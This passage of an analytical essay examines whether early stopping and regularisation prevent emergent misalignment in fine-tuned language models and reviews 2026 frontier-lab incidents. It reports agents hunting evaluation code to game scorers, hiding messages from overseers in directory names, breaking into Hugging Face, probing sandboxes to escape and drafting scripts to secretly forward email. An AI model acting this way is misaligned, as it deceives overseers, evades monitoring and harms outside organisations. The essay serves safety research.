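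OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the final model, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not choose among checkpoints of GPT-4o and instead cut the learning rate to 3 per cent of the default. The model kept 97.7 per cent of its performance on the task, and the gap between the insecure and secure copies fell by 76.5 per cent, from 2.38 points to 0.56. In the quadratic bowl, the result depends almost entirely on the product of the learning rate and the number of steps, so cutting the rate to 3 per cent is roughly like stopping after 3 per cent of the run. They tried only one reduced rate, and another might have worked better.

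In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result. They tried different learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong run that combined better broad alignment with a similar or lower training loss. The two results are compatible, because a model can do nearly as well on a coding test while its training loss is noticeably higher. But if Zhang and colleagues' result is typical, a gentler schedule helps because the model fits the data less closely, not because it learns a harmless way to fit them equally well.

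### When the task and the harm arrive together

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested truthfulness, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. In 13 runs the model became significantly less truthful, compared with seven runs that failed the alignment test. In 11 of those 13, at least one checkpoint still passed the truthfulness test after the model had learned over 90 per cent of the task.

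In the other two, stopping early did not help. The last checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (seed 200) to pass was at step 3, when the model had learned 5.9 per cent of the task. For Llama-3.1-70B (seed 100) it was at step 12, when the model had learned none of it. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that some models first learn something general, such as being deceptive, and that writing insecure code is then a special case of it. Coding skill and untruthfulness grow together, so no checkpoint has one without the other.

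That DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run is also one of the five successes in the table. It passed the alignment test at step 36 but had failed the truthfulness test at every checkpoint after step 3. A developer who relied on the alignment test alone would have kept an untruthful model.

Medical data gave much worse results. All 12 open models became misaligned when the researchers trained them on reckless medical advice. One had no checkpoint that passed the alignment test. For the other 11, the last passing checkpoint came between steps 1 and 4, when training loss had gone through an average of 38.6 per cent of its total fall. The highest figure was 72.4 per cent, so no model met the 90 per cent standard for avoidable misalignment. The 93 per cent figure for code measures coding skill rather than training loss, which may explain part of the difference.

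Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to how close the training data are to the test. Reckless advice about patients already shows a lack of concern for people's safety, which is one of the things the test measures. To the extent that the test measures the task itself, a stopping rule can't let the model learn the task without also failing the test. Truthfulness was easier to separate from the medical task. Seven of the 12 models became less truthful, and four of those had a passing checkpoint after at least 90 per cent of the fall in loss. Schreiber and Goldstein report this as four out of six because they leave out a model with no passing checkpoint.

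Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, also found that the harm appears early in fine-tuning on medical data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and evaluated a checkpoint every two steps. Malicious answers began at steps 14 to 16, in the first 3 to 4 per cent of the run, while invented facts increased from step 2. They propose treating an increase in invented facts as a warning to stop training. They report that this warning comes 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious answers, although the onsets they give are only six or seven checkpoints apart. When they trained the model on faulty mathematics, invented facts increased in the same way but malicious answers stayed close to zero, so the warning would have ended that run unnecessarily. They did not test whether stopping at this warning works.

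### What a passed test is worth

A checkpoint in these experiments passed if it showed no statistically significant degradation, which is a weaker condition than showing no degradation. By the usual standard, a difference is significant if two equally aligned models would show one at least as large by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. A non-significant difference may mean that the models are equally aligned, or only that the measurements are too noisy to reveal a real difference.

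In Schreiber and Goldstein's final scores, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 100 scored 1.34 points worse than its secure copy, but the run counted as unaffected because chance would produce a gap of that size about 20 per cent of the time. The gaps for Qwen3-235B were smaller, at 1.02 and 1.21 points, but counted as misalignment because the scores were less noisy. The reported probability implies that the true gap for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.7 to 3.4 points. The upper end exceeds the 3.06-point gap in one of the two DeepSeek-V3.1 runs. A stricter rule would fix the largest acceptable gap in advance and pass a checkpoint only if the whole plausible range lay below it.

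The baseline for the comparison can also shift, because some models became less aligned after training on secure code. A checkpoint could therefore pass despite being less aligned than the original model, as long as it was not clearly worse than the secure-code copy.

Choosing the latest checkpoint that passes adds another problem, because each checkpoint has a chance to pass by luck. If a test catches a certain level of misalignment 80 per cent of the time, and four checkpoints are misaligned at that level, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent, assuming independent errors. The test makes similar errors on neighbouring checkpoints, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 20 per cent. The chosen checkpoint's score is therefore biased towards looking better than it should, as held-out loss is once it has been used to decide when to stop training.

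The bias grows if developers keep using the same 240 sentences to choose learning rates, penalties and data. This selects partly for models that are better aligned and partly for models that happen to do well on those sentences, so the remaining flaws will increasingly be ones the test doesn't measure. As with held-out loss, the remedy is a second test, on different material, that isn't used to make these choices.

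### Penalties and what they cost

A penalty lets training run to its full length but limits how much it can change the model. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compared several such methods on Qwen2.5-7B in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They had in mind a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and would want a model to learn the customer's task, however odd, without changing in any other way.

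Fine-tuning here trains the model to imitate examples, with no proxy reward. A KL penalty keeps the fine-tuned model's outputs close to the original's on those examples. LDIFS, a feature-space penalty, instead uses the squared distance between the two models' internal activations at every fifth layer.

The other methods work less directly. Preventive steering adds a "persona vector" to the model's activations during training. This vector is the average difference between the activations when the model follows an instruction to be evil and when it follows one to be helpful. Because the vector already supplies the evil trait, training needs to change the weights less to produce it, and the developers remove the vector afterwards. Inoculation prompting works similarly, but uses a prompt that tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant. Interleaving mixes in ordinary good examples,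 5 per cent in this comparison. In the best version, the researchers chose examples on which deliberately misaligned models did much worse than an aligned one, and left out refusals.

The next table averages their results over four datasets: insecure code, and harmful legal, medical and security advice. "Trained behaviour" is the share of bad answers on the subject of the training data. A higher share counts as success here because it means the model learned its task better.

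| Method | Broad misalignment (%) | Trained behaviour (%) | Incoherent general answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

The KL penalty removed over 90 per cent of the broad misalignment and nearly half of the trained behaviour. It also stopped the model from learning a harmless task in which the researchers swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols. Ordinary fine-tuning got 30 to 38 per cent of the answers right, while the model with the KL penalty got at most 1 per cent, no better than before training. The original model also failed completely on questions in Faroese, but there the penalty did not prevent learning, and the model scored 44.6 per cent with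 it and 41.6 per cent without it. One possible reason is that the original model was confident about the meaning of a plus sign but uncertain in Faroese. Moving probability away from a confident answer increases KL divergence much more.

The feature-space penalty had almost no effect at the strength the researchers chose. Preventive steering was the most effective against broad misalignment but failed badly in reinforcement learning. A smaller model solved 66 per cent of school mathematics problems before training and 91 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers steered it at the strength used in the table, it solved only 38 per cent. With a KL penalty, it solved 88 per cent.

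Interleaving selected examples gave the best overall result. This method changes the training data rather than adding a penalty, much like moving the coin in CoinRun. The added examples are cases where a model that is bad only on one subject gives a different answer from one that is bad in general. Each figure in the table averages only four runs, one for each dataset, so small differences between methods mean little.

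### Blocking selected features

A penalty could have fewer drawbacks if it applied only to the parts of the model involved in the misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried this on Llama-3.1-8B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into many separate features. They first fine-tuned the model on incorrect financial advice until it became broadly misaligned, then looked for features that had changed in layer 20 of the model's 32. They kept the 20 features that could both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one.

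They fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on those features. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

(max(0, z − z₀))²

where z is its activation in the model in training and z₀ its activation in the original. If z₀ is 2.0, a rise to 2.5 costs 0.25 and a fall to 1.5 costs nothing. Features that fall with misalignment have the mirror image of this penalty.

Without the penalty, 40 per cent of answers on a separate set of prompts were misaligned. A penalty coefficient of 1,000 reduced this to 21 per cent. A coefficient of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of answers were then incoherent. The same 20 features, found using only financial data, also worked when the training data were bad advice on other subjects or insecure code. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that the method balanced safety and task performance better than a KL penalty, inoculation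 prompting or steering.

The reported size of the effect varies with the version of the method. *BLOCK-EM* reports a reduction in misalignment of up to 95 per cent in one conference abstract and up to 97 per cent in another. In the full paper, the main comparison across six subjects gives a 93 per cent reduction, with 2.72 percentage points more incoherent answers and a 4 per cent relative loss on the trained task. One variant in the additional tests reached 97.71 per cent. The 93 per cent figure is the better guide to how the method performs without a search for its best version.

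These results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, the misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when they froze the layers after layer 20, which counts against the idea that those layers had learned to work around the penalty. It disappeared when they replaced the activations at layer 20 with those of the original model during generation. They then found other features in the same layer that could control the misalignment, and blocking both sets of features kept it consistently lower. Continued training most likely produced the same behaviour through features that the penalty didn't cover. The protection therefore depended on both the penalty and the short training run.

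### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

In *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues investigated why training produces broad misalignment when a narrow fault would be enough to fit the data. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones.

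They then tried to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't work well. With one bad example in six, the model still became broadly misaligned. At a dilution of one to 12, the broad misalignment was gone, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time. A KL penalty worked when they applied it only to questions on other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. This suggests that the serious drawbacks of Kaczér and colleagues' KL penalty came partly from applying it to the training task itself. To apply the penalty only to other subjects, developers have to know which ones matter and collect questions about them.

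Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared a broad and a narrow solution by measuring the norm of the learned change in the weights. The broad solution reached a lower loss on the medical training data with a smaller norm. Its loss also rose more slowly when they added random noise to the weights. When they removed the KL penalty from a narrow model and continued training, the model went back to the broad solution.

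This suggests that a weight penalty would not make training favour the narrow solution. In LoRA fine-tuning, the trained matrices start with no effect on the model, so an L2 penalty on the change they make pulls the model back towards the original. Suppose the broad solution has a loss of 1.00 and a norm of 2, and the narrow one has a loss of 1.05 and a norm of 3. Without a penalty, the broad solution's loss is lower by 0.05. With λ′ = 0.1, the totals are 1.20 and 1.50, and the gap grows to 0.30. No positive penalty strength can reverse the order, because the broad solution has both the lower loss and the smaller norm. A very strong penalty would suppress both solutions, but it would also stop the model from learning the task. This is a fairly direct inference, but the experiments compared only norms and did not test different strengths of weight decay.

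A KL penalty favours the narrow solution, unlike a penalty on weight changes, which favours the broad one. The broad solution's KL divergence from the original model was about twice that of the narrow solution, even on medical questions, although it required a smaller change to the weights.

Why the broad solution fits the medical data better is less clear. One of the researchers suggested that a narrow model has to recognise medical questions and will sometimes fail, and that these rare failures increase the loss sharply. For example, a broad model that always gives the expected bad answer a probability of 0.90 has a loss of 0.105. A narrow model might give it 0.95 on 95 per cent of questions, but 0.01 on the 5 per cent it fails to recognise as medical. Its average probability is slightly higher, at 0.903, but its average loss is 0.28. A commenter objected that language models are very good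 at recognising medical questions. Another thought that a change of personality takes less data to learn than a rule about when to behave differently, which fits the argument that training favours compact solutions.

Because the broad solution has a smaller norm, a short run might also reach it first. That fits the medical training, where misalignment appeared early, but not the large models that learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. Nobody has yet compared the norms of the two solutions across the datasets where the order differs.

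### Prevented or only hidden?

Low misalignment on a standard test can also mean that a model has learned the behaviour but doesn't show it under ordinary conditions. Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that some models trained with weaker KL penalties gave no misaligned answers at first, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the learned change in the weights. Models trained with stronger penalties did not become broadly misaligned even with this scaling.

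Schreiber and Goldstein tested two early-stopped models with hostile instructions, such as a system prompt telling them to be evil. Under that prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45 per cent of the time at the early checkpoint, compared with 74 per cent after full training and 36 per cent for the secure-code copy. Early stopping seems to have prevented most of the increase. Under three hostile prompts, Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 per cent of the time at the early checkpoint, compared with 52 to 53 per cent after full training and 21 to 27 per cent for the secure-code copy. Qwen3-235B had apparently learned much of the misalignment before it failed the ordinary test.

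*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same problem with three other defences: diluting the bad data with good data, fine-tuning afterwards on helpful and harmless examples, and inoculation prompting. With each defence, a model could appear aligned on standard questions but remain broadly misaligned when the prompt contained certain cues, which were sometimes hard to predict. This is a reason for caution about interleaving, which is also a form of dilution and which Kaczér and colleagues evaluated mainly on standard questions. A developer testing a defence should at least repeat the test with hostile prompts and prompts that resemble the training data.

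### A changed persona or a goal?

In most of these tests, a model completes a sentence or answers a question. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication with GPT-4o, the gap between the insecure and secure copies was largest, at 32 percentage points, on the question "What is your wish?", and nearly as large on a question about being ruler of the world. It was only 2 points on a question from someone who has had enough of her husband. The models had changed most in what they wrote about their own desires. But a model can write that it wants power without choosing actions because they lead to power, and an observer could predict many of the answers by assuming that the model writes as a villain would.

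Several of the results fit this persona explanation. Activations from a model told to be evil can prevent the misalignment, and 20 features found using financial advice control it across quite different subjects. About 40 steps of fine-tuning with small added matrices seem unlikely to build a new planning procedure. If such a model can plan, it probably learned to in earlier training, which these stopping rules and penalties didn't affect.

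A persona can still lead to goal-directed behaviour. A model that consistently plays a power-seeking character, with tools and over many steps, might well pick actions for their effects, and the behavioural definition doesn't depend on whether it is playing a part. Schreiber and Goldstein's closest test of this was MACHIAVELLI, which measures ethical behaviour in settings where misconduct can earn reward. GPT-4o's safety score was 66.9 per cent after training on insecure code and 80.8 per cent after training on secure code. These scores are evidence about the model's choices as well as its statements, but a model playing a villain who picks the cruel option whether or not it achieves anything would also score badly.

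To test whether a misaligned model is pursuing a goal or has only changed its manner, researchers could give it a task with two routes to an outcome it claims to want, such as avoiding shutdown, and then close one of them. A model with only a changed manner might go on making threats, while a goal-directed model should switch to the other route, and should try neither if the outcome were already certain. Repeating the test at each checkpoint and penalty strength would show whether the methods that make the model's answers less hostile also affect what it tries to bring about.

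## What frontier developers do, and what their systems show

The fine-tuning experiments all started from finished models, so they reveal little about the stages in which a model acquires most of its abilities. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous collection of text. Reinforcement learning then trains it to solve problems and carry out tasks. Developers often regularise both stages, but usually not to prevent overfitting.

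### Pretraining ends when the budget runs out

A language model usually sees most of its pretraining text only once or a few times. The loss on a new passage just before the update is in effect a held-out loss, because the model hasn't yet learned from that passage. Training loss and held-out loss therefore fall together, and a patience rule doesn't trigger. D'Angelo and colleagues checked this in small language models and found a generalisation gap close to zero, even without weight decay.

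The training run ends when it has used up its computing budget. The computation required is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways of dividing the budget between them. Compute-optimal training, which aims for the lowest loss for a given amount of computation, uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers who want a small model that needs less computation to run may use 2,000. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes about as much computation as training one with 1 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. With batches of the same size, the small model goes through ten times as many training steps, so it is under ten times as much optimisation pressure if pressure is measured in steps, but about the same if it is measured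 in computation.

Developers also tend to fix the length of a run before it starts, because the learning rate follows a schedule. In the cosine schedule that both research groups used, the rate falls smoothly and reaches its lowest value at the last planned step. A checkpoint from the middle of the run still has noise from the high learning rate, so it is usually worse than the final model of a run planned to be half as long.

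A compute-optimal run ends while its loss is still falling, and in that sense it doesn't fully optimise the objective. The run's length depends on how much computing power the developer can afford, not on a rule that stops training once the model has learned enough. If the developer can afford more next year, the next run will be longer.

### Weight decay in a single pass

The developers of GPT-3 wrote in 2020 that they used weight decay for "a small amount of regularization". D'Angelo and colleagues doubt that regularisation is its main effect, because a model that sees its data once has almost no overfitting to prevent. They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps on web text. The model finished with a lower training loss when they used weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 than when they used none. An ordinary L2 penalty had the same effect.

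The benefit comes late. In an earlier study of larger models, which D'Angelo and colleagues set out to reproduce, weight decay pulled ahead only after about 80 per cent of the run. They explain this by the effective learning rate, which weight decay raises by keeping the weights small. For a simple model with a constant learning rate α, the remaining error after t steps is at most about

(1 − αμ)^t × (initial error) + α s²

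where μ is the lowest curvature of the loss and s² is the variance of the gradient noise. The first term is what the model has yet to learn, and a higher rate removes it faster. The second is noise, which a higher rate makes worse.

Suppose that the initial error and s² are both 1 and μ is 0.01. After 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the two terms are 0.135 and 0.10, for a total of 0.235. At a rate of 0.3, they are 0.002 and 0.30, for a higher total of 0.302. If an engineer then cuts both rates tenfold and the noise settles to its new level, the totals fall to about 0.145 and 0.032. The run that started at 0.3 now has a much lower total, so an engineer who compared the two settings before the cut would have chosen the wrong one.

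To test the explanation, D'Angelo and colleagues trained a model without weight decay on a learning-rate schedule that reproduced the effective rate of the runs that used weight decay. Its loss followed the same course as theirs throughout. But this worked only with 32-bit numbers. With bfloat16, a shorter format that most developers use to save time and memory, the model without weight decay diverged in the middle of training. The format keeps only 7 bits for the fractional part of a number, so the next value it can represent after 1 is about 1.008. In another experiment, with longer inputs and a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without weight decay broke down late in training and never recovered. Weight decay prevented this, and so did a lower learning rate, but the lower rate slowed training.

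In single-pass pretraining, then, weight decay mainly helps a model fit its training data. When it appears in a developer's recipe for such training, its effect is nearly the opposite of a restraint on what the model can learn. D'Angelo and colleagues ran no truly large-scale experiments, and they soften the "never" in their abstract to "seldom valuable as an explicit regularizer" in their conclusion.

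### Strong regularisation returns when text runs short

This could change, because developers' computing power is growing much faster than their supply of text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3 per cent a year, while the computing power spent on pretraining quadruples each year. After five years at those rates, developers would have 16 per cent more text and about a thousand times as much computing power. They would then have to repeat their data many times, and overfitting would return.

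To imitate that situation, Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a 300-million-parameter model's held-out loss eventually rose as it made more passes through the text. Even with the best number of passes for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

They then searched for the best combination of weight decay, learning rate and number of passes at each size.

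| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of passes | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |

For the two largest models, the best weight decay coefficient is 3.2, which is 32 times the usual 0.1. Their optimiser shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times this coefficient. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that receives no gradient halves in about 220 steps with a coefficient of 3.2, compared with about 6,900 steps with 0.1. A weight therefore stays large only if the training data keep producing gradients that maintain it.

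With these settings, held-out loss fell steadily as the models grew, from about 3.8 to 3.5 according to the formula Kim and colleagues fitted, with a predicted limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. They note that this agrees with theory for simple regression models, in which optimal regularisation removes double descent. They also used a modified form of early stopping, choosing the number of passes by held-out loss. They compared complete runs of different lengths instead of checkpoints from one run because each length needs its own learning-rate schedule.

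The best amount of regularisation also depended on whether a model would be used alone or in a group. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models gave a lower loss than any single one, and the best members for a large group were trained with more passes over the data and less weight decay than the best single model. Each member overfitted more, which may have helped the group pick up different features of the text. A developer training such a group would deliberately choose regularisation that looks too weak for a single model.

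*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the finding to diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden words. These models had seemed to make better use of scarce data than ordinary ones. With strong weight decay, the two kinds had comparable held-out losses, so some of the apparent advantage may have come from too little regularisation in the ordinary models. Random masking still helped when added to strong weight decay.

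The return to repeated data matters for safety because it recreates the conditions of the small-network experiments. In those experiments, in-context learning faded when a network saw the same images many times without a weight penalty, and lasted when the penalty was moderate. Strong weight decay chosen to reduce held-out loss might therefore preserve general procedures in language models, including any procedure for search. This is a guess, since Kim and colleagues measured loss and benchmark scores. Their models were also much smaller than frontier models, and there is no reason to expect a coefficient of 3.2 to suit a model a thousand times larger.

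### Reinforcement learning and the cost of a KL penalty

Some reinforcement-learning recipes keep a KL penalty, while others, such as the one for GLM-4.5, leave it out to speed up training.

The formula for the best penalised policy shows how much a penalty can hold back learning. Suppose a checker rewards a correct solution with 1 and anything else with 0, and the starting model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts. The best policy solves it 96 per cent of the time with β = 0.1, 13 per cent with β = 0.2, and 0.7 per cent with β = 0.5. A developer who wants the model to learn solutions it almost never finds at first has to make the penalty very weak or remove it.

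But a penalty strong enough to keep a wrongly accepted trick rare also keeps the model from learning honest solutions that are equally rare. The conflict is worse on long tasks, because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.001 nats per token comes to 100 nats over 100,000 tokens. With β = 0.1, the penalty is then 10 units of reward, while the task's reward is at most 1.

The usual stopping rule also doesn't carry over easily. The closest equivalent to held-out loss is reward on new tasks, but if the same kind of grader assigns that reward, it may keep rising as the model learns to cheat.

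### Cheating that increased during a run

OpenAI observed something like this in its own training. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks using tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model, whose reinforcement learning had begun in May or June, was mainly responsible. Afterwards OpenAI searched the records of a training run that had contributed to that model.

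Complex cheating became more frequent as the run went on. Agents looked for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected network settings and probed the limits of their tools. One agent, asked to recreate a software package, found a previously unknown flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package into its submission and received a high reward. Training reinforced this kind of behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods later.

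Unauthorised communication between agents also rose during the run. Agents that were supposed to work alone left notes for one another in a service for installing software. OpenAI believes this began as a generalisation from other training in which agents were allowed to work together. The increases in cheating and in unauthorised communication may have had separate causes, so the run doesn't show that learning to cheat made the model worse in other ways.

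A stopping rule based on the rate of cheating might have ended the run while that rate was still low. OpenAI did have early signs. The first note on the improvised message board dates from 12 May, and an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access later that month. But nobody had set a rule for stopping the run based on those signs, and the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant the signs were. OpenAI measured the increase using monitors it improved after the incident, once it knew what to look for. As in the fine-tuning experiments, early stopping would have required a test for the unwanted behaviour to be in place before training began.

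OpenAI's account doesn't mention a KL penalty or early stopping, so it doesn't show whether a penalty was absent, too weak, or present and ineffective.

### Agents that found another route

The July incident provides better evidence of goal-directed behaviour than most laboratory tests. OpenAI was evaluating its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a hidden string of text, called the flag. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had solved before, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

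*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises findings from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Within about four hours, agents had worked out a general method for generating the flags without solving the tasks. They then worried that the automatic scorer would detect the cheating. About 1,200 agents used the message board during the week of the investigation, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive or tamper with it.

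The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so agents that already had it gained nothing by continuing. An observer who knew the real scoring rule but not the agents' beliefs would have expected them to stop. Their behaviour is much easier to predict if we assume they chose actions for the effect they expected on the score.

Events also produced a rough version of the test with two routes to the same outcome. In early July OpenAI's security team blocked one way of gaining greater access and rebuilt the software service, which incidentally erased the message board. By 8 July agents had set up a new board by hiding messages in directory names. Some agents gave up their own attempts, submitting early so that hidden code would run and report back on the scorer. A fixed habit of cheating would not easily explain such varied methods.

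This evidence has limits. The evaluators had told the agents to attack software and obtain a flag, so the agents' aim grew out of an assigned task, although their methods went far beyond it. The agents also influenced one another, and some refused to take part. METR and Redwood read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Some agents weighed one plan against another there, which is a kind of search in text, the kind that transformers can continue for many steps. The investigators did not look inside the network for a separate objective or a search procedure.

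OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. The weights were the same in both cases, so a low rate with that setup doesn't show that training had left the model without the tendency.

### What the incidents can establish

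Other developers had similar trouble in 2026. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found cases involving three organisations. Since these companies train their models separately, the problem is unlikely to be specific to one company's training method.

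Some of the incidents are weak evidence of bad intentions, though. In one test of OpenAI's models by the security company Irregular, the fictional target shared a name with a real website, and a set-up mistake had left the model connected to the internet. OpenAI reports that the model attacked the real site believing it was part of the simulation, and a better goal would not have corrected that belief.

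Greater persistence played a part in other cases. OpenAI describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging service, but its benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then made the submission. Earlier models had been less persistent and had not found a way out. A less capable or less thoroughly trained model might have caused less trouble by giving up, as the weaker agent in the CoinRun example did by getting stuck.

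Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports a case, disclosed by OpenAI on 18 November 2026, in which an agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the cause was safety training meant to make models resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads. If that is right, the behaviour came from what the training rewarded, and stopping earlier or regularising more strongly would have weakened the protection against prompt injections along with the unwanted behaviour.

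The incidents show that developers' current methods do not reliably keep capable agents within their permitted scope, but not what any one method contributed. The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to investigate the motives behind such behaviour and how they arose from training and deployment. To study early stopping, OpenAI could run its new infrastructure test on saved checkpoints and see when the tendency appeared and how much skill the model had by then. To study a KL penalty, a developer would need at least two training runs that differed only in the strength of the penalty. The outside investigation could not make either comparison. Greenblatt notes that the agreement with OpenAI limited it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and nearly all of its data came from a single week in July.

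### Pauses in training are a different measure

Several developers halted or delayed training in 2026, but this was not early stopping. A pause interrupts a run that the developer expects to resume. If a developer pauses a 10,000-step run at step 6,000 for two weeks and then continues with the same objective, the model still gets all 10,000 updates, whereas early stopping at that step would leave it with 6,000.

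OpenAI announced its first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. During the pause it tightened the isolation of its training environments and extended its monitoring.

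A second pause followed in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links it to an internal research model that escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September, and reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company expected to pause again as new problems appeared. Reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found.

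These repairs make it harder for a model to act on an unwanted goal but do not change what training selects for. OpenAI is adding graders that judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward it for stopping safely when the task is broken or impossible. An agent that gives up on an unsolvable problem would then get more reward than one that looks for the answer on someone else's server. These graders change the reward itself, and so what training selects for, whereas early stopping and a KL penalty only limit how far training optimises the existing reward.

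OpenAI's new monitoring comes closer to a stopping rule. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. Unlike held-out loss, it is designed to detect the behaviour that developers want to prevent.

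Monitoring also adds a new point of failure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood, in a pilot review earlier that year, found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI has told them that it has fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. If developers repeatedly adjust training until the alerts stop, they may select for models whose misbehaviour the monitors miss, just as repeated use of one alignment test selects for flaws that the test doesn't detect.

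Anthropic's delay is even further from early stopping, because the training run had not begun. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the decision and that the main purposes were to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

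In the same essay, Amodei proposes a rule closer to early stopping. It would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. A measurement of the model could then end a training run, as in early stopping, but it would measure what the model can do. The Sokoban agents began to plan long before they reached their full skill, so a model might reach a threshold for overall skill well after it gained the ability the threshold was meant to catch.
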